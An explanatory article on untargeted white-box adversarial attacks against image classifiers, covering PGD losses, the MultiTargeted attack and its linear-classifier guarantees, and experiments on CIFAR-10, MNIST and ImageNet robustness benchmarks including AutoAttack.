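# Output diversity in untargeted white-box adversarial attacks on image classifiers

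## Untargeted attacks and the meaning of output diversity

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. With images, the change can be too small for a person to notice, yet the model may name a different object with high confidence. Adversarial attacks are procedures for finding such images, and researchers use them mostly to test models meant to withstand them. An untargeted attack counts any wrong answer as a success, which leaves open which wrong answer to look for. Since 2019, several research groups have argued that untargeted attacks succeed more often when they spread their search over several wrong classes, or over a wider range of model outputs, instead of pursuing one class throughout. This spread is usually called output diversity.

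### Logits, perturbation sets and kinds of attack

An image classifier takes an image $x$, a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. A classifier with $C$ classes computes logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ and predicts the class with the highest logit. Most classifiers also turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so an attacker can work with the logits alone.

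Suppose a classifier knows three classes and receives a photograph of a cat (the numbers are invented):

| Image | Cat | Dog | Truck | Prediction | Highest wrong logit minus true logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | Cat | −1.5 |
| Perturbed | 2.9 | 3.2 | 0.4 | Dog | +0.3 |

The perturbation lowered the cat logit by 1.1 and raised the dog logit by 0.7. Neither change would have been enough alone.

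A test of this kind needs a limit on how much the image may change, since anyone can fool a classifier by swapping the cat for a real dog. The perturbation set is the collection of all images the attack may use. Its most common form is

$$S(x) = \{x' \in [0,1]^d : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon\},$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values and $\|x' - x\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any one of them. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so $\epsilon = 8/255$ lets every value move by up to eight of those steps, all at the same time. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, explain that researchers choose such thresholds so that the true label should stay the same everywhere in the set. They add that resistance to these small changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

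In the white-box setting, the attacker can compute the model's outputs and gradients, and so knows how a small change to each pixel would change each logit. Few real attackers have this much access, but Carlini and Wagner (2016) called the assumption realistic in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, because an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack it, and use the resulting adversarial images against the original.

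A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. The untargeted goal is easier to reach, since every targeted success is also an untargeted success. Carlini and Wagner left untargeted attacks out of their study, describing them in a footnote as a more efficient but often less accurate alternative to attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the result closest to the original image. Much of the later work on output diversity amounts to an attempt to recover that accuracy without attacking every class.

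### How the search works

No one can check every image in the perturbation set. The attacker instead picks a loss function $L$, a number that grows as the model comes closer to an error, and climbs it. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made popular:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_S\left( x^{(k)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left( \nabla_x L(z(x^{(k)}), y) \right) \right).$$

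Here $y$ is the true class and $\alpha$ is the step size. At each step, the attack computes the gradient of the loss, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss. The projection $\Pi_S$ then moves any value outside the perturbation set back to its edge. Auto-PGD (APGD) is a later version that adds momentum and sets the step size automatically.

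Three losses recur in this literature:

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}} = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad L_{\mathrm{margin}} = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y, \qquad L_{\mathrm{DLR}} = \frac{\max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

Cross-entropy, $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$, is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. The margin loss, also called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, is shown in the last column of the cat table. The attack has succeeded once this loss rises above zero. The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss divides the margin by the gap between the largest logit, $z_{\pi_1}$, and the third largest, $z_{\pi_3}$.

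*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced that division to address a weakness in cross-entropy. When a model gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD without a direction to step in. Large logits alone can cause this. Croce and Hein divided all the logits of one such CIFAR-10 model by a constant, which doesn't change its predictions, and PGD became much more effective against it. Such rescaling does not change the DLR loss.

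Cross-entropy's second weakness, which bears on the choice of wrong class, is that it can be higher for a failed attack than for a successful one. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give the ten logits of two perturbed versions of one image, both within 8/255 of the original. In the first, the attack fails because the true class has a logit of 1.438 and the highest wrong class only 1.036. The true class's probability is down to 30%, but the other 70% is spread over nine classes. In the second, the true class has a higher probability, 35%, but the attack succeeds because a single wrong class has 57%. Cross-entropy is higher for the failure (1.196) than for the success (1.057), while the margin loss orders them correctly, at −0.40 for the failure and +0.50 for the success. Raising many wrong classes at once in the same image therefore doesn't help an attacker. The case for diversity concerns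 trying different wrong classes at different points in the search, or in different runs.

A PGD run stops improving when it reaches a local maximum, a point from which every small step lowers the loss, but a better point may lie elsewhere in the perturbation set. Attackers therefore usually use random restarts. They draw a new starting point at random from the set, run PGD again, and count the image as broken if any run succeeds. To study what restarts achieve, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at points about as far from one another as random points would be, yet the cross-entropy values at those points were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would find significantly better maxima than PGD.

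The conjecture was roughly right about loss values, but loss values don't determine whether an attack succeeds. The two images from Liu and colleagues differ by only 0.14 in cross-entropy, yet only one fools the model. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy for their CIFAR-10 model under the strongest attacks they tried. The public leaderboard RobustBench now lists 44.04% for the same paper's entry, a difference of about 200 images in a test set of 10,000.

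### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly at every point of the perturbation set. Croce and colleagues note that computing it is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead measure the share of images on which a particular attack failed. A successful attack produces an error that anyone can verify by running the model, but a failed attack doesn't show that no error exists. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a stronger attack lowers the bound.

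Certification methods instead prove that, for some images, no allowed perturbation causes an error. One small network on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. But it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. For models not trained for certification, the provable figure is usually far below the measured one, and attacks still give the better estimate.

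Evaluators of defences have learned from experience to distrust weak attacks. Defensive distillation, a training method from the mid-2010s, appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then broke it on every image they tried. In 2020, Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, and robust accuracy fell by more than ten points for 13 of them.

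A weak attack can also rank defences in the wrong order. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists robust accuracy for a set of ImageNet models under both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack, on the same 1,000 images. One model's accuracy is 55.1% under PGD and 50.1% under AutoAttack, while others drop by little more than two points. A wide residual network leads a small vision transformer by 48.4% to 46.0% under PGD, but trails it by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack. The second gap is only seven images, so the reversal may be noise, but chance is a less likely explanation for the loss of the lead.

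RobustBench exists to make such comparisons fair. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on every model themselves, and they exclude designs that block gradient-based attacks without making the model much more robust, such as classifiers with random components. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted the entries in each part of the leaderboard and averaged their clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) and their accuracy under AutoAttack. Most studies of output diversity report their results in the settings below.

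| Dataset | Classes | $\epsilon$ | Test images | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8/255 | 10,000 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 8/255 | 10,000 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 4/255 | 5,000 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

An undefended CIFAR-10 classifier scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack. The best CIFAR-10 entry on the leaderboard, a model from 2024, scores 73.71% under attack, and the best CIFAR-100 entry scores 42.67%. These scores are upper bounds on robust accuracy. The leaderboard has a separate column for cases where another attack did better than AutoAttack, and in that column one entry falls from 71.28% to 64.20% and another from 18.50% to 7.40%.

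### The wrong class to chase

The margin loss contains only two logits, that of the true class and that of the wrong class with the highest logit at the current search point. PGD with this loss therefore pushes the input towards that wrong class, even though the model may not predict it anywhere within $\epsilon$ of the original image.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, illustrated the problem with a linear classifier of a single input. A similar case with invented numbers runs as follows. The attacker may shift the input by any $\delta$ between −1 and 1, and the wrong logits compare with the true one like this:

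$$z_{\mathrm{dog}} - z_{\mathrm{cat}} = -1 + 0.8\,\delta, \qquad z_{\mathrm{truck}} - z_{\mathrm{cat}} = -3 - 3.3\,\delta.$$

At the original input, $\delta = 0$, dog scores well above truck. The margin loss rises as $\delta$ grows, so PGD moves to $\delta = 1$ and stops there. Dog is still 0.2 short of cat at that point, and no allowed perturbation produces dog. The only possible error is truck, which beats cat by 0.3 at the opposite end, $\delta = -1$. Cross-entropy weights every wrong class in proportion to its probability, but dog's probability is so much larger than truck's that the cross-entropy gradient at the original input also points toward $\delta = 1$.

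Random restarts help somewhat in this example. Truck is the leading wrong class below $\delta \approx -0.49$, so about a quarter of random starting points lead to success with the margin loss. In a deep network, the success rate may be much lower. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, pointed out that random changes to the pixels can leave the logits almost unchanged, in which case every restart begins with the same leading wrong class. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, also found that when they ran APGD with the margin loss on CIFAR-10, the leading wrong class changed during the search for only 1.36% of images.

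That figure shows that a standard attack settles on one wrong class early. For many images, the class that leads at the start may also be the easiest to reach, and steps spent on other classes are then wasted. The gain from diversity is therefore limited by how often another class is easier to reach, which has to be measured. The proposed methods direct the search toward other classes in different ways. MultiTargeted runs a separate targeted attack for each wrong class, Output Diversified Initialization (ODI) picks starting points with deliberately different logits, and conjugate gradient attacks change the search direction so that a single run travels further.

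### Three meanings of diversity

Researchers use "diversity" to mean three different things. The first is the spread of search points in input space, or how far apart the attacked images are when compared pixel by pixel. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues measured this with a score that is higher when an attack's recent search points are less clustered. Tashiro and colleagues focused on the second, the spread of logits, which is the distance between the lists of scores the model produces at different points. The third comes from a later paper by Yamamura's group, *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024), which defines output diversity as variation in the leading wrong class during the attack, or how many wrong classes the search pursues.

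Attack results can be diverse in one of these senses but not in another. The 100,000 runs of Mądry and colleagues ended at images far apart in input space, but that distance alone doesn't show which wrong classes had the highest logits there. Spread of logits and variety of classes can also differ. If the logits are listed in the order cat, dog, truck, and cat is the true class, the points (3, 2, 0) and (6, 5, −4) are 5.8 apart, yet dog is the leading wrong class at both. The points (3, 2.1, 2.0) and (3, 2.0, 2.1) are only 0.14 apart, but the leading wrong class changes from dog to truck.

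In the unreachable-dog example, the attack succeeds by moving toward a different class. Greater distance between images or between logits helps in this case only if it causes that change. An experiment that finds both greater pixel spread and more successful attacks therefore does not by itself show that variety of classes caused the improvement.

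## The theoretical case for attacking each wrong class separately

In the dog and truck example, PGD fails because the current logits determine which class the margin loss targets. The obvious remedy is to run one targeted attack for each wrong class and count the image as broken if any run produces an error. Evaluators did this before anyone had a theory of why it should help. Carlini and Wagner called it the best-case attack, and on ImageNet they sampled 100 of the 1,000 classes to save time. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advised evaluators to try it alongside an ordinary untargeted attack. Many untargeted attacks lower the model's confidence in the true class, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in another, and the two searches can end at different images. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving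 Adversarial Robustness?*, used the method under the name MultiTargeted. Later that year an overlapping team, Gowal and colleagues, worked out when it is certain to succeed.

### One logit difference per restart

MultiTargeted replaces the margin loss with a single logit difference, whose wrong class stays fixed for a whole run:

$$L_t = z_t - z_y, \qquad t \ne y.$$

Each restart uses a different $t$. The attack goes as follows:

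1. List the target classes. By default these are all the classes except the true one.
2. Take the next class $t$ on the list and draw a random starting point from the perturbation set.
3. Run PGD on $z_t - z_y$ for $K$ steps.
4. Check the model's prediction after each step. If it is any class other than $y$, stop and report a success.
5. If the run fails, return to step 2. After the last class, go back to the top of the list, and continue until the restarts run out.

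Step 4 keeps the attack untargeted, since a run aimed at "truck" that produces "dog" still counts as a success. The attack also takes no more computation than ordinary PGD with the same total number of restarts. With ten classes and 180 restarts, each of the nine wrong classes gets 20 restarts.

When there are many classes, the attacker can shorten the list to the $T$ wrong classes with the highest logits. On ImageNet, $T = 10$ reduces one pass through the list from 999 runs to ten.

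### A one-dimensional example

Take a linear classifier with three classes, of which class 0 is the true one. Its input is a single number, which the attacker may shift by any $d$ between −1 and 1. The wrong logits compare with the true one like this (the numbers are invented):

$$z_1 - z_0 = -0.5 + 0.3d, \qquad z_2 - z_0 = -0.5 - 0.7d.$$

At the original input, the logits of both wrong classes are 0.5 below the true class's, so comparing them doesn't help choose which class to attack. Class 1's logit never exceeds the true class's, and is still 0.2 below it at its closest, when $d = 1$. Class 2's logit exceeds the true class's once $d$ falls below about −0.71, and is 0.2 above it at $d = -1$.

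The margin loss follows whichever line is higher, so its graph is a V with its lowest point at $d = 0$. PGD climbs the side of the V on which it starts. The end points for each loss are:

| Loss | Start below $d = 0$ | Start above $d = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Margin loss | $d = -1$, value +0.2: error found | $d = 1$, value −0.2: no error |
| $z_1 - z_0$ | $d = 1$, value −0.2: no error | $d = 1$, value −0.2: no error |
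| $z_2 - z_0$ | $d = -1$, value +0.2: error found | $d = -1$, value +0.2: error found |

With the margin loss, a random start falls on the side that leads to a successful attack half the time, so at least one of two restarts succeeds with probability $1 - 0.5^2 = 75\%$. MultiTargeted also uses two runs but targets a different class in each, and it always succeeds.

Gowal and colleagues illustrated a case with the same 75%, and a harder one in which two restarts succeed only 25% of the time. In the harder case, a single run therefore succeeds about 13% of the time, so ordinary PGD would need 21 restarts to reach a 95% chance of success.

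Cross-entropy does better than the margin loss in this example. It accounts for both wrong classes, and class 2's logit difference changes faster, so the cross-entropy gradient points toward $d = -1$ from any start below about 0.85. A single run therefore succeeds from about 92% of starting points. But in the dog and truck example, the cross-entropy gradient at the original input pointed the wrong way, and an attacker can't know in advance whether it will do so for a given image.

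### A million random classifiers

To measure how often this failure occurs, Gowal and colleagues generated a million random linear classifiers, again with a single-number input and shifts between −1 and 1. They drew every weight and bias uniformly between −1 and 1 and took the class with the highest logit at the original input as the true one. They then considered only the classifiers for which some allowed shift causes an error. With three classes and two restarts, ordinary PGD found an error in 96.16% of these cases, and MultiTargeted found one in all of them.

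All the failures came from classifiers with only one reachable class, meaning only one wrong class that an allowed shift can lift above the true class. On these classifiers, ordinary PGD succeeded 92.39% of the time. The two percentages imply that about half of the attackable classifiers had only one reachable class.

With two reachable classes, ordinary PGD never failed, because following the margin loss always led it to an error. Both wrong classes start below the true one, so each can overtake it only at the end toward which its own line rises. If the lines rise toward opposite ends, there is an error at both ends. If they rise toward the same end, the margin loss also rises toward that end from every starting point.

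When they added classes and gave ordinary PGD $C-1$ restarts, PGD still failed more often the fewer classes an attacker could reach. They call a small number of reachable classes the hallmark of a good classifier. If that is right, ordinary PGD is least reliable on the models that most need a careful test. We can learn little about image classifiers from the percentages themselves, because real weights aren't uniform random numbers and image classifiers have thousands of inputs.

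### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 3.1 applies when the classifier's logits are linear functions of the input everywhere and the perturbation set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The usual limit on the largest pixel change gives a box, which is convex. Under these conditions, MultiTargeted with at least $C-1$ restarts always finds a point that maximizes the margin over the set, so it finds an error if one exists. Ordinary PGD with the margin loss or cross-entropy has no such guarantee.

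The proof relies on the difference between maximizing a convex function and maximizing a linear one. The margin loss of a linear classifier is the maximum of several linear functions, which makes it convex, like the V above. A convex function can have several peaks of different heights at the edge of the set, and the starting point determines which one gradient ascent reaches. Cross-entropy is also convex for a linear classifier and has the same problem.

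A single logit difference is linear, and ascent on it can't stop at a poor maximum. Suppose a run stopped at a point $p$ although another allowed point $q$ had a higher value of $f = z_t - z_y$. The straight line from $p$ to $q$ lies inside the set, and along it

$$f(p + s(q - p)) = f(p) + s\,[f(q) - f(p)], \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

This value rises as soon as $s$ leaves zero, so $p$ wasn't a local maximum after all. Each run, given enough steps of a suitable size, therefore reaches the best point for its class. The best of the $C-1$ results is the best point overall, because the order of two maximisations doesn't matter:

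$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} \; \max_{t \ne y} \, (z_t - z_y) \;=\; \max_{t \ne y} \; \max_{x' \in S(x)} \, (z_t - z_y).$$

This identity holds for any classifier and any perturbation set. An attacker who could solve each of the $C-1$ problems on the right exactly would therefore find an adversarial example whenever one exists. The theorem needs linearity and convexity only to ensure that gradient ascent solves each problem.

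The same argument applies to ordinary PGD on a linear classifier. At any local maximum of the margin loss, the margin for the leading wrong class must also be at its maximum, or the loss could still increase. Ordinary PGD therefore ends at one of the same $C-1$ points that MultiTargeted visits, but which one it reaches is random.

Gowal and colleagues extend the result to models whose logit differences are strictly monotonic. In one dimension, this allows a curve that bends but never reverses direction, so it still has only one peak. Theorem 3.2 also relaxes the condition by requiring linearity only inside the perturbation set, which the search never leaves. $C-1$ restarts therefore still suffice, however irregular the network is elsewhere.

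### Where the guarantee stops

Image classifiers are not exactly linear inside the perturbation set, but their last layer usually is. One can therefore treat the earlier layers as a distortion of the set and the last layer as a linear classifier on the distorted set. If the distorted set is not convex, the proof no longer works.

An appendix by Gowal and colleagues gives two examples with a non-convex set, both using a linear classifier with two input numbers and three classes. In one, the margin loss reaches the best perturbation from a larger area of starting points than MultiTargeted does. Shifting the input slightly reverses this result, so which attack is better can depend on small details of the geometry.

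Ordinary PGD can win because changing class in the middle of a run sometimes helps. Consider a classifier with bent logit differences (the numbers are again invented):

$$z_1 - z_0 = -0.2 - 0.2\,|d - 0.5|, \qquad z_2 - z_0 = -1.1 + |d + 0.5|.$$

From $d = -1$ to $d = 0.375$, class 1 has the largest difference, and that difference rises. Beyond that point, class 2 has the largest difference, which rises to +0.4 at $d = 1$. The margin loss therefore increases over the whole range, so ordinary PGD finds the error from every start. MultiTargeted's run for class 1 moves toward $d = 0.5$, where the model is still correct. Its run for class 2 moves to $d = -1$ if it starts below −0.5. With one run per class, MultiTargeted misses the error about one time in five.

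Gowal and colleagues somewhat overstate the guarantee when they say it carries over whenever the set of attainable logits is convex. PGD searches over images, and its objective can have several local maxima there even when the set of attainable logits is convex. Suppose a model has two classes and its true-class logit never changes. Its attainable logits form a line segment, which is convex, but the wrong-class logit may have two local maxima, and PGD can stop at the lower one. The two theorems are unaffected because they assume linearity.

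### How linear real classifiers are

For an actual network, then, the theory suggests, but does not guarantee, that MultiTargeted should do well where the model is nearly linear within $\epsilon$ of the image. To test for near-linearity, Gowal and colleagues drew 100 random points from the perturbation set around each of ten test images, computed the gradient of a logit at each point, and collected the gradients in a matrix. They then computed the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the gradients extend along each of several perpendicular directions. In a linear model the gradient is the same at every point, so only one singular value is nonzero. The more the gradient's direction varies between points, the more slowly the singular values fall off after the largest.

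They applied the test to three adversarially trained models (models trained on attacked images) for MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. The smallest model was the closest to linear. They also attacked all three with 1,000-step runs at $\epsilon = 0.3$. The table gives robust accuracy.

| MNIST model | PGD, 180 restarts | MultiTargeted, 20 restarts per class | MultiTargeted, 180 restarts per class |
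|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
| Gowal and colleagues, similar size | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
| Gowal and colleagues, small | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |

The first two columns of results use equal compute. In that comparison, MultiTargeted did better only on the small model, by 57 of the 10,000 test images, and did worse on the other two by 40 and 98. With nine times as many runs, it roughly matched the other attack on those two. One would expect this if the loss for a single class has several peaks, because each class then needs many starting points, and dividing the restarts among nine classes leaves too few for each. But there are only three models, and the small one is also much less robust than the others, so near-linearity may not be the whole explanation.

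Croce and Hein saw the same reversal with different attacks. Their attacks were generally stronger when targeted at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes than when untargeted with five restarts, but on MNIST the untargeted versions were stronger.

The CIFAR-10 models that Gowal and colleagues tested were closer to linear than the MNIST models, and MultiTargeted was the stronger attack on CIFAR-10. The smaller perturbation limit on CIFAR-10 may explain part of this contrast. It is usually 8/255, about a tenth of the MNIST limit of 0.3, and a smooth function is closer to linear over a shorter distance. The test therefore doesn't show whether the difference comes from the data or the perturbation limit.

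Newer measurements support, with some reservations, the view that robust models are close to linear within the usual perturbation limits. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) measured how much the gradient changes, relative to its original length, with distance from an image in a robust CIFAR-100 model and a robust ImageNet model. The gradient hardly changed along random directions. It changed more along its own direction, which is closer to the path an attack follows, because small deviations added up. The logits along the path from an image to its adversarial example were also close to the values predicted by the gradient at the original image.

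The logits followed visibly less straight paths in one of their examples, an ImageNet image that AutoAttack had failed to break. Melamed and colleagues conjecture that models are less linear around images that are hard to attack. If so, average linearity overstates the support for the theory, because two attacks of similar strength differ only on a few hard images, where the linear approximation would be at its worst.

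Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, studied the surfaces where two classes score equally. They compared normally and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks on 100 test images, searching around each image for the nearest errors in up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter, but they were still somewhat curved at every point examined.

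In most cases, adversarial training also increased the number of different wrong classes among those errors. This seems to conflict with the view that good classifiers have few reachable classes, the condition under which ordinary PGD did worst in the simulation. But Paiton and colleagues did not limit their search to a fixed $\epsilon$. For the robust network, the changes became visible from about the twentieth direction on, so many of the classes they counted may be unreachable for a standard attack.

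### Whether every class needs a run

The guarantee requires $C-1$ runs, which take little compute for ten classes but a great deal for a thousand. Targeting only the top $T$ classes saves time but loses the guarantee, since the only reachable class may not be among them. In the dog and truck example, an attack with $T = 1$ would target only dog and fail.

For a linear classifier there is a better way to rank the classes. Melamed and colleagues prove that the class with the closest error, measured in straight-line distance, is the one with the smallest value of

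$$\frac{z_y - z_t}{\|\nabla z_y - \nabla z_t\|_2}.$$

The numerator is the gap to close, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which the attacker can close it. In the dog and truck example, the ratio is 1/0.8 = 1.25 for dog and 3/3.3 ≈ 0.91 for truck, so truck is within the limit of 1 and dog is not, even though dog has the higher logit. When the limit applies to the largest pixel change, the exact rule for a linear classifier divides by the sum of the absolute gradient differences instead of the Euclidean length.

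The MALT attack computes this ratio for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and runs targeted attacks on the nine with the best ratios. Melamed and colleagues show two ImageNet images that MALT broke and AutoAttack did not. MALT succeeded by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits, while AutoAttack's targeted runs cover only the nine highest.

Such images are rare. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared attacks on the three most probable wrong classes with attacks on all of them. Attacking three classes achieved about 99% of the full attack's performance on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and took about 3% of the time on CIFAR-100. Gao and colleagues also attack the classes in order of probability and stop at the first success, so only images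 that resist every attempt require the full computation.

A single run that starts well can also come close to the result of attacking each class separately. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) uses cross-entropy to initialise the search and the DLR loss for the rest. In the best version, a few early steps also push the image away from whichever class currently ranks tenth. On one robust CIFAR-10 model, this attack lowered robust accuracy to 67.44%, compared with 68.23% for ordinary APGD with the DLR loss and 67.29% for targeted APGD. It fell short of targeted APGD by only 15 images and took a seventh of the time. On an SVHN model the gap was wider, with robust accuracy of 64.72% under the single run and 64.02% under targeted APGD. One run per class is enough for a linear classifier, but the theorems don't rule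 out success with less computation.

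## Tests of targeting each wrong class in turn

Trained image classifiers aren't linear, so only experiments can show whether MultiTargeted finds errors in them that ordinary PGD misses. Gowal and colleagues ran these experiments in 2019 on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST models. In 2020, Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted attacks on 45 models.

### Equal numbers of gradient steps

An attack that gets nine times as many runs will usually break more images, whatever its targets, so Gowal and colleagues gave both attacks the same total number of gradient steps. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, each attack had 180 restarts of 1,000 steps, or 180,000 steps per image. They also gave ordinary PGD an advantage by searching over optimisers, losses and step sizes for each model and reporting the strongest variant, while MultiTargeted kept the same optimiser and step sizes throughout.

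Three of the models had public leaderboards, where researchers competed to lower the model's accuracy the most. Two came from Mądry and colleagues, one for CIFAR-10 and one for MNIST. The third was a CIFAR-10 model trained with TRADES, a method that balances accuracy on unaltered images against accuracy on attacked ones. The table gives robust accuracy on 10,000 test images, so a difference of 0.01 percentage points is one image.

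| Model | $\epsilon$ | Best earlier attack | Ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted | PGD+MT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 53.44% | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.07% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 88.42% | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.36% |

MultiTargeted caused misclassification on 46 more images than ordinary PGD for the first model and 63 more for the second. On MNIST, where each attack had ten times as many restarts, it succeeded on 22 fewer images than PGD. Gowal and colleagues attribute the reversal to the MNIST model being far from linear.

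The last column shows a combined attack, PGD+MT, which rotates through the nine logit differences and the margin loss. Gowal and colleagues added the margin loss because it is sometimes more efficient than the separate logit differences. PGD+MT uses about 11% more compute than MultiTargeted. It broke two more images than MultiTargeted on the first CIFAR-10 model and no additional images on the second. On MNIST it broke seven more, but Gowal and colleagues put little weight on this because PGD+MT also had 200 extra restarts.

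They also counted an image as broken if any of the three attacks had broken it. This lowered the TRADES model's robust accuracy to 53.05%, so ordinary PGD broke at most two images that MultiTargeted had missed. The MNIST model's robust accuracy was 88.18%, only three images lower than under ordinary PGD alone. On each dataset, the stronger attack broke nearly every image that the weaker one did.

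These gains are small compared with the gain from careful tuning. The TRADES leaderboard listed an accuracy of 56.53% under a 1,000-step attack with standard settings. Gowal and colleagues used the same 1,000 steps for 20 restarts of a tuned PGD attack and lowered accuracy to 54.05%, so the model misclassified 248 more images. An evaluator with a badly tuned attack would gain more from tuning it properly than from changing its targets.

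### Where extra restarts stop helping

After tuning, however, ordinary PGD improved little with more steps. Increasing the steps per image from 1,000 to 180,000 lowered the TRADES model's accuracy from 54.05% to 53.70%, a difference of 35 images. With the same 180,000 steps, MultiTargeted made the model misclassify 63 more images than PGD did.

Gowal and colleagues saw the same levelling off when they varied the number of restarts on four CIFAR-10 models. The two additional models were a network they had trained themselves and a 106-layer network from *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* MultiTargeted was the stronger attack on all four. On the model from Mądry and colleagues, MultiTargeted with one restart per class was also more effective than ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts.

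One would expect this if, for some images, very few random starting points lead the margin loss to a reachable class. If each run on such an image has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, all 180 runs fail more than 80% of the time.

The difference is largest for the 106-layer network. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* reports 61.10% accuracy under untargeted PGD and 56.30% under MultiTargeted, a gap of 480 images. The comparison didn't control for compute, but the levelling off makes it unlikely that more restarts would have closed most of the gap.

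MultiTargeted can outperform ordinary PGD without targeting all nine wrong classes. When it targeted only the two highest-scoring wrong classes and both attacks used the same number of steps, it was clearly stronger on every CIFAR-10 model except the one from Mądry and colleagues, or three of the four. On all three ImageNet models that Gowal and colleagues tested, it was stronger with two or more target classes, out of a possible 999. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from a separate run targeting the second or third class.

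### Two ImageNet defences that became equal

Another research group built two of the ImageNet models, which were variants of the same 152-layer network. One had extra blocks intended to filter noise out of its internal features. The group had trained both variants on attacks aimed at randomly chosen wrong classes, with $\epsilon = 16/255$, and the one with the extra blocks resisted such attacks better.

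Gowal and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on both variants, using the first 1,000 test images. The denoising variant looked more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two looked equally robust under MultiTargeted, even though the denoising variant classified slightly more unaltered images correctly (66.8% against 64.1%).

Their explanation is that if the denoising variant resists random targets better, fewer of the 999 wrong classes are probably reachable for a typical image. In their simulation with linear classifiers, ordinary PGD did worst when few classes were reachable. It would therefore miss more errors on the denoising variant than on the plain one, making the denoising variant look more robust than it is. This is plausible, but nobody counted the reachable classes in either network.

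The result is consistent with the designers' own tests, which measured resistance to randomly chosen target classes. If attacks can push a model into only one of the 999 wrong classes, almost every randomly targeted attack will fail, but an untargeted attack can still succeed.

### Targeted attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack, the ensemble that RobustBench runs on every model, contains two attacks that target classes one at a time. Its four components run in order, and an image that one of them breaks doesn't go on to the next:

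1. APGD with cross-entropy, untargeted, in a single run of 100 steps.
2. APGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, with one run of 100 steps for each of nine classes.
3. FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, also with one run of 100 steps for each of nine classes.
4. Square Attack, which changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

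The nine classes are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST these are all the wrong classes, so the second component works like MultiTargeted with one restart per class. Its loss for a target $t$ is

$$L_{\mathrm{T\text{-}DLR}} = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}.$$

The denominator includes the fourth-highest logit, $z_{\pi_4}$, so that the attack still has a gradient when the model predicts the true class and the target ranks third. In that case, the denominator of the ordinary DLR loss would make the fraction exactly −1 whatever the logits were.

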